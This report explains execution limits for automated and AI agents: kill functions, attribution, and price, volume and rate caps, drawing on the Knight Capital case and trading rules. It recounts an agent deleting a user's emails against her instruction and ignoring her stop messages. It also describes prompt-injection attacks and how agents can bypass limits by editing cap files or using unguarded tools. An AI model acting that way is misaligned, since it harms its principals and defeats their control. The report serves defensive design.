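# Execution limits for automated agents: cancelling actions, attributing them, and capping their price, volume and rate

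## What execution limits are and why trading adopted them

An execution limit is a rule that restricts what an automated agent can carry out. Software outside the agent enforces the rule, whatever the agent decides. For example, a broker's computer may refuse any order above a set value, and a payment service may decline purchases once a day's spending reaches a ceiling. Financial markets have relied on these rules for years because trading programs send and cancel orders far faster than anyone can read them. Developers now face the same problem with AI agents that buy, pay, write, delete and trade on someone's behalf, and many of the controls they propose come from trading.

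The main reason for the limits is speed. An automated system can repeat an error thousands of times before anyone notices, while a clerk would notice after a few wrong tickets. In November 2010, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted its Market Access Rule, which made brokers responsible for the risks that their connections to the exchanges create for themselves, other traders and the market as a whole. Less than two years later, a large broker that lacked several of the required controls lost more than $460 million on one morning's trades.

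### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital Americas was a broker-dealer, a firm that trades for customers and on its own account, and it accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The details of its failure come from the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), to which Knight consented without admitting or denying the findings.

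The incident centred on an order router called SMARS, which received "parent" orders from other parts of Knight's platform and filled each one by sending one or more "child" orders to exchanges and other venues. The router's code still contained a function named Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg relied on a counter that added up the shares traded for each parent order to determine when the function should stop. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. The fault went unnoticed for seven years because the function was not in use.

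In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail orders, due to open on 1 August. Knight's new code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting sent with an order) that used to switch Power Peg on. Knight rolled the code out in stages from 27 July, but a technician did not copy it to one of the router's eight servers. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the work, and nobody noticed the mistake.

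The first sign came at about 8:01 on the morning of 1 August, when an internal system began emailing staff about some pre-market orders, with the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 such emails before the market opened at 9:30. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), which retells the case as a lesson for AI systems, describes them as automated alerts that were not acted on. The SEC, however, found that Knight had not designed the messages as alerts and that staff generally did not read them.

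Once the market opened, seven servers handled the new retail orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter and so kept sending child orders for parents that were already full. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the parents were full, but nothing passed that information to the router. In about 45 minutes, 212 parent orders produced over 4 million executions in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares. That is nearly 1,500 executions a second, averaging about 100 shares each. Knight unintentionally ended up owning roughly $3.5 billion of shares in 80 stocks and short roughly $3.15 billion in another 74, meaning that it had sold shares it did not have. Other traders were affected too, because in 37 of the stocks the price moved by more than 10 per cent while Knight accounted for over half of the trading.

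Knight's engineers looked for the fault while the router was still connected to the market. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, a natural response to a fault that appears on release day. This left the old code on all eight servers, so orders arriving with the flag set off Power Peg on the other seven as well. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists automated rollback among the controls the case calls for, along with checking every server and removing dead code. The last two would have prevented the failure, but rolling back the code alone, automatically or not, would have spread it. Disconnecting the router would have stopped the orders even if nobody knew what was wrong.

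### The missing controls

Knight had checks against erroneous orders in its customer interface, its order management system and its system for filling orders internally. But orders passed through all of these checks before they reached the router, where the error arose.

The SEC found that Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving SMARS with the orders entering it. Such a comparison would have revealed the fault without any knowledge of Power Peg, flags or servers, because a few hundred orders were going in and millions were coming out. Knight did cap the price of parent orders and their children at 9.5 per cent away from the best price in the market. The cap did not apply to orders that arrived before the open for the opening auction, as the 212 had. Even where it applied, it would not have limited the number of wrong orders at ordinary prices.

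The unwanted shares piled up in an internal account, the "33 Account", which had a gross position limit of $2 million. Knight had not linked that account to a firm-wide capital threshold that would block further orders, so the limit did not stop the trading. Its main risk-monitoring tool, PMON, displayed positions after the trades had happened. PMON generated no automatic alerts about the firm's exposure, did not show the limits, and fell behind when volume was heavy. Senior staff saw the position growing at the open, but they had no guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system, and Knight had no procedure for halting SMARS when it behaved abnormally.

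Knight knew how to build an automatic stop, since one of its trading groups already had strategies that shut down by themselves when they breached a profit-and-loss limit. But it had not asked where else such a stop was needed. Its initial compliance assessment largely listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, and did not cover what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its desks traded on leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million, but it fixed that system without looking for similar gaps elsewhere.

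Much of this subject depends on the distinction between a gate and a detector, which Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026) draw in *TradeGauntlet*, a simulator for testing controls on trading agents. A gate is a check that every proposed action must pass before it takes effect. A detector inspects actions afterwards and raises an alert. Knight had a number for its 33 Account that could have served as a gate's threshold, and a screen, PMON, that could have served as a slow detector if staff had watched it closely.

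### The life of an order

The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) defines an order as "any firm indication of a willingness to buy or sell a security". Because the indication is firm, somebody else can trade against an order once it is in the market without asking whether the sender still means it.

A person or a program decides to place an order, which is then submitted to a broker or an exchange that accepts or rejects it. An accepted order may trade at once, or it may wait, for example because nobody will yet trade at the price it names. A waiting order is a pending action, meaning an action that the agent has submitted but that has not taken effect and can still be cancelled. Every order ends in execution, cancellation, rejection or expiry.

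Part of an order can be finished while the rest is still pending. *Order State Changes*, from FIX Trading Community, which maintains a widely used message standard for electronic trading, gives the example of an order for 10,000 shares. After 2,000 shares trade, the sender asks to cancel, but another 3,000 trade before the request arrives. The broker acknowledges the request and marks the order "pending cancel", with 5,000 shares left. The same request can then have two outcomes. In one, 1,000 more shares trade and the broker cancels the last 4,000. In the other, all 5,000 trade first and the broker rejects the request as too late. Interactive Brokers' *understanding order status message* also warns customers that an order is not cancelled, and may still execute, until confirmation arrives.

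An AI agent here is a language model that acts through software tools. To move money or delete a file, the model writes a request in an agreed format, and ordinary software carries it out. In the experiments of Nandi and colleagues, a model received the state of a simulated market every 60 seconds during a 12-minute session, along with its open orders, its completed trades and the reason for any rejection. It replied with new orders as structured text. If the software could not parse a reply, it did nothing until the next round, which is a sensible default because some replies will be malformed. This arrangement leaves room for a gate between the model's request and its execution.

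The same stages describe agents that have nothing to do with markets, as the table sets out for a payment.

| Stage | A stock order | An AI agent's payment | What a limit can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | A trading program chooses to buy 10,000 shares | The model writes a request to pay a supplier | Nothing: the limit does not act on the decision |
| Submission | The broker's system receives the order | The payment service receives the request | A gate can refuse it |
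| Pending | The order waits, wholly or partly unfilled | The payment waits for release | A kill function can cancel it |
| Effect | Shares change hands | Money leaves the account | Nothing: only compensation remains, such as a refund or an opposite trade |

The analogy is weakest in the third row. An order may rest in the market for hours, but an email or a file deletion usually takes effect as soon as the tool runs, unless a developer has built in a pending stage. The gate is therefore more important for agents that take such actions than it is in trading. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent safety, considers workplace agents that act through email, calendars, customer records and code repositories. It warns that a single injected instruction, a command that an outsider hides in material the agent will read, can set off mass emails, deleted data or misused credentials.

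### Three families of limit

Cancellation applies to any action that is still pending. Its strongest form is the kill function, which can immediately cancel any or all pending actions of an agent or a firm and block new ones. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) notes that EU rules already require algorithmic traders to have a kill function, and proposes the same controls for AI trading agents. Blocking new orders would have helped Knight more than cancelling pending ones, because its orders were executing almost as fast as the router sent them. A kill function could not have reversed the completed trades, but if they executed at a steady rate, stopping after five minutes would have left Knight with about a ninth of the shares it ended up with.

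Attribution links each action to the agent that took it and to the agent's principal, the person or organisation that the agent acts for and that answers for the action. US markets attach this information to the order itself. Under the SEC's *Rule 613 (Consolidated Audit Trail)* (2017), codes identify the broker and the account holder, and regulators can follow an order from its creation through any change or cancellation to its execution. Attribution doesn't block any action, but without it nobody can tell which agent to stop or whose allowance an action should use up. Knight's 33 Account, for example, mixed positions from several sources, so staff who saw it growing on the day of the incident could not quickly work out where the shares were coming from.

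Caps restrict price, volume and the number of messages. A price collar blocks or cancels orders outside a band around a reference price; Knight's 9.5 per cent rule was one. A volume cap restricts how much one action or a set of actions may buy, spend or change. A throttle restricts how many actions or messages an agent may send in a given time. Each misses cases that another has to catch. Nandi and colleagues point out that a gate may reject an order for 60 lots (a lot is a standard trading quantity) but accept six orders for 10 lots each at the same price, because it checks each order separately. Knight's executions averaged about 100 shares, which suggests that a size cap on single orders would have done little there either, because it was the number of orders and their total that were abnormal.

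### Bounding harm without predicting the decision

These limits work even if nobody knows why the agent acted. Suppose a gate allows at most *r* actions a minute, each worth at most *v*, and it takes *T* minutes to notice trouble and stop the agent. The total value that can get through is then at most *r* × *v* × *T*. With 20 payments a minute, a ceiling of $50 each and five minutes to stop, that is $5,000, whether the cause is a missing counter, a model's misreading of an invoice or a hidden instruction in an email. If *r*, *v* or *T* has no ceiling, and no separate cap applies to the total, the total is unlimited. At Knight, *v* was small, but *r* and *T* were large.

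Experiments with language models give some support for this approach. Nandi and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 to quote prices to both buyers and sellers in their simulated market. In 10 of 30 sessions without a gate, the model placed an order that traded against another of its own. Adding one sentence about conduct to the prompt cut this to 2 sessions in 30. With a gate, there were none. The zero is unsurprising, because the gate refuses exactly the pattern that the detector counts, but the gate's advantage is that the result did not depend on the model understanding the rule. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) reports a similar approach in a system for prediction markets, where traders buy contracts on the outcomes of events. Fixed checks outside the prompt test every order before submission, and each refusal comes with a reason that an auditor can read.

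Execution limits can also block good orders that look like bad ones, because they don't take into account why an order was placed. In the experiment with Sonnet, the gate cut the volume that the model both bought and sold by about 15 per cent. Of the 89 refusals, 63 came from a rule on how many price levels the model could quote at once, and only 16 came from the rule against trading with itself. Whoever sets a limit still needs to understand what normal activity looks like and how much the principal can afford to lose, but these are easier to study than a model's reasons.

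A limit also bounds only the quantity it measures. The most a buyer can lose on a purchase is the amount spent. But a trader who sells a call option without owning the underlying shares collects a small payment and takes on an obligation that rises with the share price, without any ceiling. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (2026), a survey of 26 AI systems for options trading, found that 14 could place such uncovered sales through their documented order path and that 13 could reach unlimited loss. A cap on the value of each order would not bound the loss on these systems. Outside finance, the mismatch between what a limit measures and the possible harm is often worse. For example, an agent that deletes a single file would stay within almost any limit on the number of deletions, but it may delete the wrong file.

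Sources differ on how widely builders of AI agents apply limits. According to *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026), most financial agents in real use act within predefined limits, with people handling escalations and exceptional cases. That may well be true of large institutions, but the survey of options systems, which covers products that ordinary customers can connect to a brokerage account, found many systems without full limits. Of the 26 systems, 22 could place orders and 17 could do so without a required human step on each order, but only 10 of the 22 had a full limit that applied before the trade. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a review of academic research, finds that papers often mention kill switches and position limits but rarely specify them in enough detail to reproduce.

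*Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* reports a problem similar to the one with Knight's 33 Account. The interface that the broker Webull offers to AI agents includes controls on the value and quantity of an order, but neither of the two functions that validate option orders calls them.

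## Deciding where the limits are enforced

A check can only catch errors that arise before an action reaches it. Knight ran all its checks before orders reached its router, so they missed a fault inside the router. Anyone who builds limits for an AI agent has to choose whether to put them in the agent's own software, at the service that carries out the action, or somewhere in between. A rule in the agent's instructions is the easiest to write, but it isn't an execution limit because nothing outside the model enforces it.

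### Limits written as instructions

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of safety and alignment at Meta Superintelligence according to PC Gamer's *I had to run to my Mac mini*, asked an open-source agent called OpenClaw to go through her email. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to take no action until she approved, but it started deleting anyway. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced her posts and a screenshot of the chat, which shows her trying to stop the agent from her phone. Between 6:00 and 6:03 pm she asked what it was doing, told it not to do that, told it to stop, and finally typed "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept issuing commands, and she had to run to the computer running it. *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent* (Çıtak, 2026) puts the loss at more than 200 emails, though the posts Willison quotes give no number.

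Yue said the agent had lost her instruction during "compaction". A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a session exceeds that limit, the agent's software compacts it, typically by replacing older messages with a shorter summary. The same instruction had worked well on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction. The instruction therefore failed on the inbox where the agent could do the most damage, and testing on the small inbox could not have revealed the problem.

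It is less clear why her messages had no effect. They reached the agent as more text for the model, so they could work only if the model read and obeyed them before its next command. One command in the screenshot carries the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". If the script contained that loop, it could have kept deleting without returning to the model.

Outsiders can also override an instruction by injecting one of their own, because a model receives its principal's rules and the emails or web pages it is working on as a single stream of text. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* cites a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, since patched, in which a specially written email could expose sensitive data without the user clicking on anything. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* collects published success rates for such attacks. In one set of tests, 10.7 to 29.6 per cent of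 attacks succeeded against three models from early 2026. In another, attacks that adapt to the defences succeeded 63.3 per cent of the time against GPT-5.4 and 92.6 per cent against Gemini 3 Pro. Those tests did not involve trading, and newer models may resist better. But even a rule that holds nine times in ten does not cap the total loss, because an attacker can try again.

The experiment by Nandi and colleagues, which added one sentence to the prompt, suggests that instructions are still worth writing. A well-instructed agent is stopped by its gate less often and gets more useful work done, but it still needs the gate for the remaining cases.

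### The Market Access Rule

Stockbrokers once relied on promises in a similar way. An exchange accepts orders only from its members and subscribers, so other traders send theirs under a broker's identifier, and the broker is legally responsible for everything traded under it. By 2010 some brokers let customers' orders go straight to the exchange without passing through the broker's systems, and some had only their customers' assurances that suitable controls were in place. Traders called it "naked" access when nobody checked the orders. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) cites an estimate that naked access made up 38 per cent of average daily volume in the US stock market.

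In the SEC's example of the danger, a faulty program sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If two minutes pass before anyone notices, the program has entered 120,000 orders worth $720 million. In the earlier formula, *r* is 60,000 orders a minute, *v* is $6,000 and *T* is two minutes. The broker cannot rely on noticing faster, so it has to limit the number and value of orders before they reach the market.

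The release adopted Rule 15c3-5, known as the Market Access Rule, which requires the broker to apply two groups of checks. The financial checks must block orders that would take a customer past a preset credit threshold, or the broker's own trading past a preset capital threshold. They must also reject orders that look like mistakes because their price or size is out of range or they appear to duplicate others. The broker must apply the price and size tests to each order or to orders over a short period, so the rule also covers errors made up of many small orders. The regulatory checks must block orders that break rules applying before entry, stop anyone from trading securities they are barred from trading, and restrict the trading systems to people and accounts the broker has approved. The broker's surveillance staff must also receive trade reports immediately after execution.

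These duties cover every order, whether a person or a program enters it. The SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) allows manual checks only for orders handled entirely by hand, such as one a floor broker takes by telephone, writes on a paper ticket and trades in person. If an electronic system plays any part in executing an order, automated checks must apply from the point where it enters that system.

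The checks must also be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". The broker must be able to monitor them directly, and only the broker may adjust them in real time. For example, a customer cannot raise its own credit limit during the trading day. The SEC reasoned that the broker should run the checks because it is responsible for the trades, and that customers who build the tools that restrain them would in effect police themselves.

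Some firms objected that a sophisticated customer's technology could be as good as the broker's, and that independent checks would add delays that some businesses could not survive. The SEC accepted that customers may have effective tools and let them add stricter limits of their own, but it did not let the broker rely on those tools to meet the rule. A broker may buy its controls from an outside company, or use an exchange's, as long as the supplier is independent of the customer and the broker investigates whether the controls work instead of relying on the supplier's assurances. The one exception is that a broker whose customer is also a registered broker may hand over some regulatory checks to that customer by written contract, if the customer knows the end client better. The first broker keeps the financial checks and the ultimate responsibility.

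Brokers can formally meet this requirement and still lose control of their limits in practice. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, a guidance page from the brokers' self-regulatory body, lists firms that did not understand how their vendors' controls worked and firms that let a trading venue set their financial thresholds. It also advises firms to make sure that temporary threshold changes are reversed.

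For an AI agent, exclusive control means that the agent cannot change its own limit. If a separate program enforces a spending cap but reads the cap from a file the agent can edit, the agent, or anyone who hijacks it, can raise the cap before spending. The agent must also be unable to change the information the limit depends on. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* recommends calculating losses from broker or exchange data instead of prices the model has extracted from its feeds, because false data could otherwise disable the limit. Likewise, approvals should come through a channel the agent cannot write to, and action categories, such as "refund" or "purchase", should come from a registry it cannot edit.

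### Five places to put a limit

A request from an agent passes through several pieces of software before it takes effect. The tool wrapper is the code that runs when the model asks for one particular tool, such as "send payment". A gateway is a separate service that receives calls to many tools and forwards the ones that pass its checks. A credential issuer supplies the keys or tokens that other services require before they act. The payment or cloud service carries out the action, and the model provider runs the model.

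| Enforcement point | Information available there | What it can block | What bypasses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool wrapper | The details of each call to one tool | Calls to that tool | Another tool, or code that the agent writes and runs |
| Gateway | Calls to all connected tools, by all connected agents | Single calls, or calls past a running total | A direct connection to the service |
| Credential issuer | Which agent wants access, to what and for how long | Whole kinds of operation, such as deleting | A key from elsewhere, or misuse of permitted access |
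| Payment or cloud service | The final amount, payee or operation | The effect itself, whichever route the request took | Another account or another service |
| Model provider | The text going into and out of the model | Further replies from the model | Another provider's model, or a script that is already running |

The tool wrapper is the weakest of these when an agent has a general-purpose tool. Yue's agent was running a command-line program for Gmail through a tool that could execute any command. A wrapper around a "delete email" tool would have made no difference, because the agent could delete email without that tool. A cap of 20 tool calls might not have helped either, since a single call can start a script that deletes 300 messages. The mail service handles each deletion, so it could count them.

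A gateway avoids this problem only if the agent has no other way to reach the outside service. The network must refuse direct connections from the agent to the service, and the gateway should hold the service's keys, because an agent that handles them can easily leak them. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* examined the published code of several trading agents and found that one, FinRobot, could pass an access token to the model in an error message when a download failed. Another, FinAgent, printed its market-data key on the screen. Both keys gave access to data, but the same mistake with a broker's key would let the agent trade without going through the gateway.

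Credentials usually limit the kinds of operation an agent can perform more than the amount. That is enough for many tasks. Yue wanted suggestions, and a read-only credential would have stopped the agent from deleting anything through that account, even after it lost her instruction. An agent that needs to delete some messages would still need a cap enforced elsewhere.

Limits enforced by the payment or cloud service can be bypassed in the fewest ways, because every route to its accounts ends there. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* compares seven fields and notes that payment services apply transaction limits, authentication and fraud checks to people and agents alike. In healthcare and law, a trained person makes the final check, such as a pharmacist or the lawyer who signs a filing, but this works only if that person actually checks. Agents that trade, handle cryptocurrency or write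 software often have neither safeguard. A payment or cloud service also has little information about the purpose of an action, so it can't distinguish a $400 payment to the wrong supplier from one to the right supplier.

A model provider handles an agent's tool requests but usually does not execute them, and it may never learn whether an action succeeded. Its main advantage is that it can cut off many customers' agents at once if they share a fault.

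A limit close to the effect is generally harder to bypass, but a limit close to the agent can take account of the task. A sensible arrangement is to put the cap on total loss at the service or in the credential and leave finer rules, such as which suppliers the agent may pay, to the gateway. Separate limits also have to be coordinated. For example, an agent with two payment cards, each capped at $500 a day, can spend $1,000 a day even if its principal intended a lower total. SEC staff warn brokers that they must coordinate their control systems if they use separate ones for different exchanges.

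### An audit of published trading agents

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* examined how often academic designs for trading agents put limits outside the model. Two reviewers screened 127 papers from 2023 to 2026 and kept the 15 that described a distinct agent in enough detail to assess. Human experts then rated each design on nine measures, using a written checklist for each measure to give full, partial or no credit. Four measures concern market shocks: whether the agent can foresee a crash, react quickly, contain its losses and recover. The other five concern attacks. No credit means that the paper describing the design gives no evidence of a control, though a running system may still have it.

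The designs did badly on market shocks, with no credit in 39 of the 60 ratings and full credit in none. Six designs received partial credit for containing losses, but none had a fixed rule to enforce a loss limit. No paper described a way to halt trading without waiting for the model. TradingAgents, the most widely used design, has a team of risk-managing models that can override a risky trade, but they work by exchanging messages and debating. A decision took more than four minutes even in the fastest configuration.

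Seven of the 15 designs had published code, so the audit also checked whether the code matched the papers. Claude Sonnet 5.5 examined each release three times against the same checklist and cited the lines of code behind each judgement. A separate automated search looked for order submission, risk limits and other critical functions. None of the seven releases had code outside the model that enforced a stop-loss (a rule that closes a position after a set loss), a position cap or a limit on total losses. In TradingAgents, the stop-loss is a field that the model fills in when it writes its report. FinAgent contains a strategy with a stop-loss, but the program never calls that strategy.

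The audit cannot show how many working products lack limits, because none of the seven releases can place an order. They produce trading decisions or run tests on historical data, so they have no orders to block. The survey of options systems in the previous section is better evidence of how common missing limits are, because most of the systems it covers can place orders. The audit does show that a developer who connects one of these releases to a brokerage account gets no outside limit from the code and has to add one.

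The papers are also a poor guide to the code. Ratings based on the papers and ratings based on the code agreed in only 39 of 63 cases. The code scored better in 21 of the others, but 10 of these were on measures of tool misuse and of harm by a hijacked agent, where a release looks safer only because it cannot trade. The code scored worse in the remaining three, all for QuantAgent, whose paper describes a risk agent and a stop-loss that the release lacks. Errors by Claude probably explain only part of the disagreement, because its three runs matched one another on 56 of the 63 ratings. However, Claude could see the paper-based ratings, which may have biased its own ratings towards them.

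Two of the releases would also undermine a limit that a developer added in a tool wrapper. ContestTrade runs Python code from the model's reply directly on the operator's computer, and FinRobot's default assistants run code written by the model without a sandbox (a closed environment for running code) or human approval. The model reads news and social media posts in the same context as these tools, so a planted headline could lead to an attacker's code running on the machine that holds the broker's key. That code could bypass the wrapper's limit, but a limit at the broker would still apply.

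### Checking every route

Anyone responsible for an agent can look for gaps in its limits by listing every route through which it can affect the outside world and marking which limit covers each one. The list should start from the agent's credentials, network connections and writable files, because a list of its official tools will miss what it can do with a browser or a command line. It should also include indirect routes, such as a file that another program or person acts on. The table applies this check to an imaginary agent that buys office supplies and whose owner believes it can spend at most $500 a day.

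| Route | Possible effect | Limit that covers it |
|---|---|---|
| Purchasing tool, through a gateway | The company card pays an approved supplier | $500 a day at the gateway; $5,000 a month at the card issuer |
| Web browser with the card details saved | The same card pays any website | $5,000 a month at the card issuer |
| Email account | A supplier accepts an order and sends an invoice | None |
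| Command line with a cloud key | The agent rents servers | None: the cloud service sends a warning but blocks nothing |
| Spreadsheet of approved invoices | Staff pay whatever it lists on Friday | None, unless staff check each entry against the original invoice |

The $500 limit covers one route in five. A rule that exists only in the agent's instructions or a limit that the agent can edit counts as "none". For each remaining entry, the owner should send a harmless test action slightly above the limit through that route and confirm that the named service refuses it.

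## Attributing each action to a responsible party

The office-supplies agent's $500 cap works only if the gateway can distinguish that agent's purchases from everyone else's. If three agents buy through one login, the gateway can cap the login, but one agent may then use up the other two's allowance. If one of them starts ordering far too much toner, the owner has to stop all three or guess which one is responsible. Attributing each purchase to an agent prevents both problems and helps people work out afterwards who should pay for the damage.

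Stopping an agent and applying a limit both require knowing immediately who is responsible for an action, so the sender has to attach that information to the action itself. Deciding who pays can take months, but the record then has to be convincing to people who may not trust whoever kept it.

### The program, its operator and its principal

When a program causes harm, the software, its operator and its principal may each be a correct answer to the question of who did it. The software is a specific running copy of a specific version of the program. The operator is the company or person that runs the software and can switch it off. The principal is whoever the software acts for. The operator and the principal are the same person when someone runs a script on their own computer, but they usually differ for a commercial agent.

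Cloudflare's *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent*, an entry in the network company's directory of automated visitors to websites, lists OpenAI as the agent's operator and marks its access as "intermediary", meaning that end users can control it. A shop that receives a request from this agent can identify the program and the operator, but not the customer. The shop needs to reach OpenAI if a bug makes the agent reload a page thousands of times, but it needs the customer if the agent places an order and the payment fails.

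The model's developer, a fourth party, may also be liable when another company builds an agent on that model and runs it. To decide who is liable, a court or an insurer needs a record of all four parties, along with other evidence.

### Order records in Europe, the US and India

Article 12 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which traders call RTS 6, requires investment firms to have a kill function. Its third paragraph requires them to be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, trading desk or, where applicable, client responsible for each order sent to a trading venue. The two duties appear together because a firm needs this information to cancel one algorithm's orders and leave the rest.

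Trading venues keep a separate record. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/580* (2017), or RTS 24, requires a venue to record up to five parties for each order:

- the member firm that submitted it
- the person or algorithm within that firm responsible for the investment decision
- the person or algorithm within that firm responsible for executing it
- any other member that routed the order through the submitting firm
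- the client on whose behalf the firm submitted it

The decision and the execution have separate fields because different programs often handle them. For example, one algorithm may decide to buy 50,000 shares while another splits that parent order into small child orders over an afternoon. If the firm buys the wrong company's shares, the fault is probably in the first program, but if the orders arrive far too fast, it is probably in the second. At Knight, the parent orders were correct and the router produced the excess child orders. A field for the executing algorithm on each child order would have pointed staff to the router.

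According to the regulation's introductory text, regulators need these details to investigate market abuse. The European Commission wanted each client to have a unique identifier so that regulators could spot one client spreading suspicious trades across several firms. But it also limited the burden on venues, which have to record only the client for whom the member submitted the order, not every client further up the chain. A regulator who wants to trace the order further has to ask that client for its records.

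The decision and execution fields cover only people and programs inside the member firm. If a customer's own AI agent chose the trade, the venue records the customer, and the agent is not recorded unless the broker or the customer keeps a note of it.

In the US, brokers and exchanges send their order records to a central database, the Consolidated Audit Trail. Under the SEC's Rule 613, each customer has a single code that stays the same across brokers. Both the account holder and anyone else entitled to give trading instructions on the account count as customers, so the database can distinguish a pension fund from the manager who trades for it. This makes it easier to follow one customer across the whole market than the European record does, but the rule doesn't require the records to identify the algorithm. An AI agent isn't a person, so its orders would appear under the names of the people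 who own the account or may trade on it.

India has gone furthest in identifying the software. *Safer participation of retail investors in Algorithmic trading* (2025), a circular from SEBI, the country's securities regulator, covers ordinary investors whose programs send orders through a broker's application programming interface (API). An API is a connection through which one program sends requests to another. The broker needs the exchange's permission for each algorithm it offers, and each algorithmic order carries an identifier that the exchange issues. The circular also settles part of the liability question in advance by treating the broker as the principal and the outside supplier of an algorithm as the broker's agent.

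The change required work throughout the industry. The National Stock Exchange of India (NSE) revised the identification number on each order so that its digits also mark algorithmic orders from a customer's direct API connection. After brokers and suppliers asked for more time, SEBI (2025) moved the start date from 1 August to 1 October 2025, and on 30 September it extended the deadline again.

Registering each algorithm makes sense if the program stays the same between approvals. An AI agent can behave differently under the same name after the provider updates the model or the owner edits the instructions. Its identifier would therefore have to refer to a version of the agent, including its model and instructions, and someone would have to decide which changes require a new identifier.

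### Identifiers and delegated credentials for AI agents

In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues argued that running instances of AI systems should have identifiers. *Provable Authority* (2026), which reviews this work and proposes its own protocol, describes the purpose as linking each instance to an accountable party. Chan and colleagues later included attribution in a wider programme of "agent infrastructure", meaning shared systems outside the agents that govern how agents interact with the world.

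An identifier alone doesn't show that anyone authorised the agent to act. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), by South and colleagues, lists three facts a third party should be able to verify: that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific human user, and that the agent has permission for the action it is attempting. The user creates a digital authorisation, the agent presents it, and the service checks that it is genuine. The paper compares this to how a calendar application gets access to someone's calendar today, usually through OAuth 2.0, which gives the application a limited token instead of the user's password. South and colleagues propose extending OAuth with credentials specific to agents. Without them, an agent often logs in as its user, and the service can't tell the two apart.

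ChatGPT's agent already signs its web requests under a scheme called Web Bot Auth. OpenAI keeps a private key and publishes the matching public key at a fixed web address, where a website can fetch it to check that the signer held the private key. This is much better evidence than the name a browser or bot sends with each request, which anyone can fake. But the signature covers only the first of South and colleagues' three facts. It doesn't show who the user is or what the user has allowed.

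*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of recent designs, describes credentials for agents that pass work to other agents. Each credential carries explicit limits, which an agent can narrow but not widen when it passes the credential on. Cryptography enforces this property, called attenuation, by letting a service that receives the credential check every step back to the original grant. The survey also notes that the choice of limits may depend on a model, and that attenuation doesn't help if the model requests far more authority than the task needs.

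The designs in the survey also differ in what they check after first granting permission. SAGA treats permission to contact an agent separately from permission for each later request. Bounded Agents keeps a history of the session so it can refuse combinations of actions that would be harmless individually, such as reading a customer file and then emailing a stranger. VERA represents delegations as a network, and when someone withdraws one, a shared agent keeps working as long as another independent line of authority still reaches it.

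In all of these designs the credential only states the limit, and the service that receives it has to apply it.

### Signed payment mandates

Payments need stronger proof than most actions because the buyer may later deny approving them. *Provable Authority* describes three industry schemes. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol authenticates agents to merchants, and the Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and the payment company Stripe, standardises the checkout. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) addresses attribution most directly because it records the user's approval as a signed mandate.

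The mandate includes a hash, a short code computed from the transaction details. If someone changes the price from $40 to $400, the new details produce a different hash, which no longer matches the one in the mandate. AP2 also ties the mandate to a cryptographic key, so a thief who copies the mandate can't use it without the key. After the payment, the protocol returns a receipt, which gives both sides a record of what the user approved and what happened.

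A valid mandate can still cause trouble if somebody uses it twice. For example, an agent that receives no reply may send the same request again, and both copies will carry a valid signature. Marking a mandate as used may not prevent this, because two copies may reach different servers at the same moment and each server may find the mandate unused. Lan and colleagues, cited in *Provable Authority*, therefore add a rule to AP2 that each mandate can be used only once, even when requests arrive together. They also tie the mandate to the context in which the agent is running, so it can't be used in another.

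*Provable Authority* proposes checking that an agent's authority is still current as well as checking the signature, because a signature proves what someone approved in the past, and that person may since have left the company or lost the right to spend. Its protocol looks up the agent's authority in the same organisational record that governs employees. It then reserves the amount against both a per-transaction limit and an overall limit before issuing a single-use credential.

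Mandates are most useful when they are specific. If a user signs for one pair of shoes at $80, a merchant can show exactly what the user approved. A mandate for "office supplies up to $500" shows who is responsible for the spending, but not whether the user wanted the particular items the agent bought.

### An order placed through a sub-agent

Suppose a company called Northgate has a treasury agent, T3, that manages its spare cash. The finance manager, Lena Ortiz, tells T3 to put some of the money into government bonds. T3 chooses a bond and asks a second agent, P8, to place the order with a broker. The table compares the records at each step when every agent has its own identity and when they all use Northgate's broker key.

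| Step | Record with separate identities | Record with one shared key |
|---|---|---|
| Ortiz instructs T3 | Grant 1: Ortiz, for Northgate, allows T3 to buy government bonds, up to $100,000, until Friday | None |
| T3 instructs P8 | Grant 2, under grant 1: T3 allows P8 to buy one named bond, up to $40,000, until 5 pm today | None |
| P8 sends the order to the broker | Order 5512, under grant 2: buy $38,000 of the bond; signed for P8 at 2:14 pm | Order 5512: buy $38,000 of the bond; Northgate's key, 2:14 pm |
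| The broker sends the order to the exchange | Order 5512: client Northgate; submitted by the broker; executed by the broker's algorithm R2 | The same |

The last row is the same in both columns because a record with the European fields never includes a client's agents. A shared key destroys only information that Northgate and its broker would otherwise have had.

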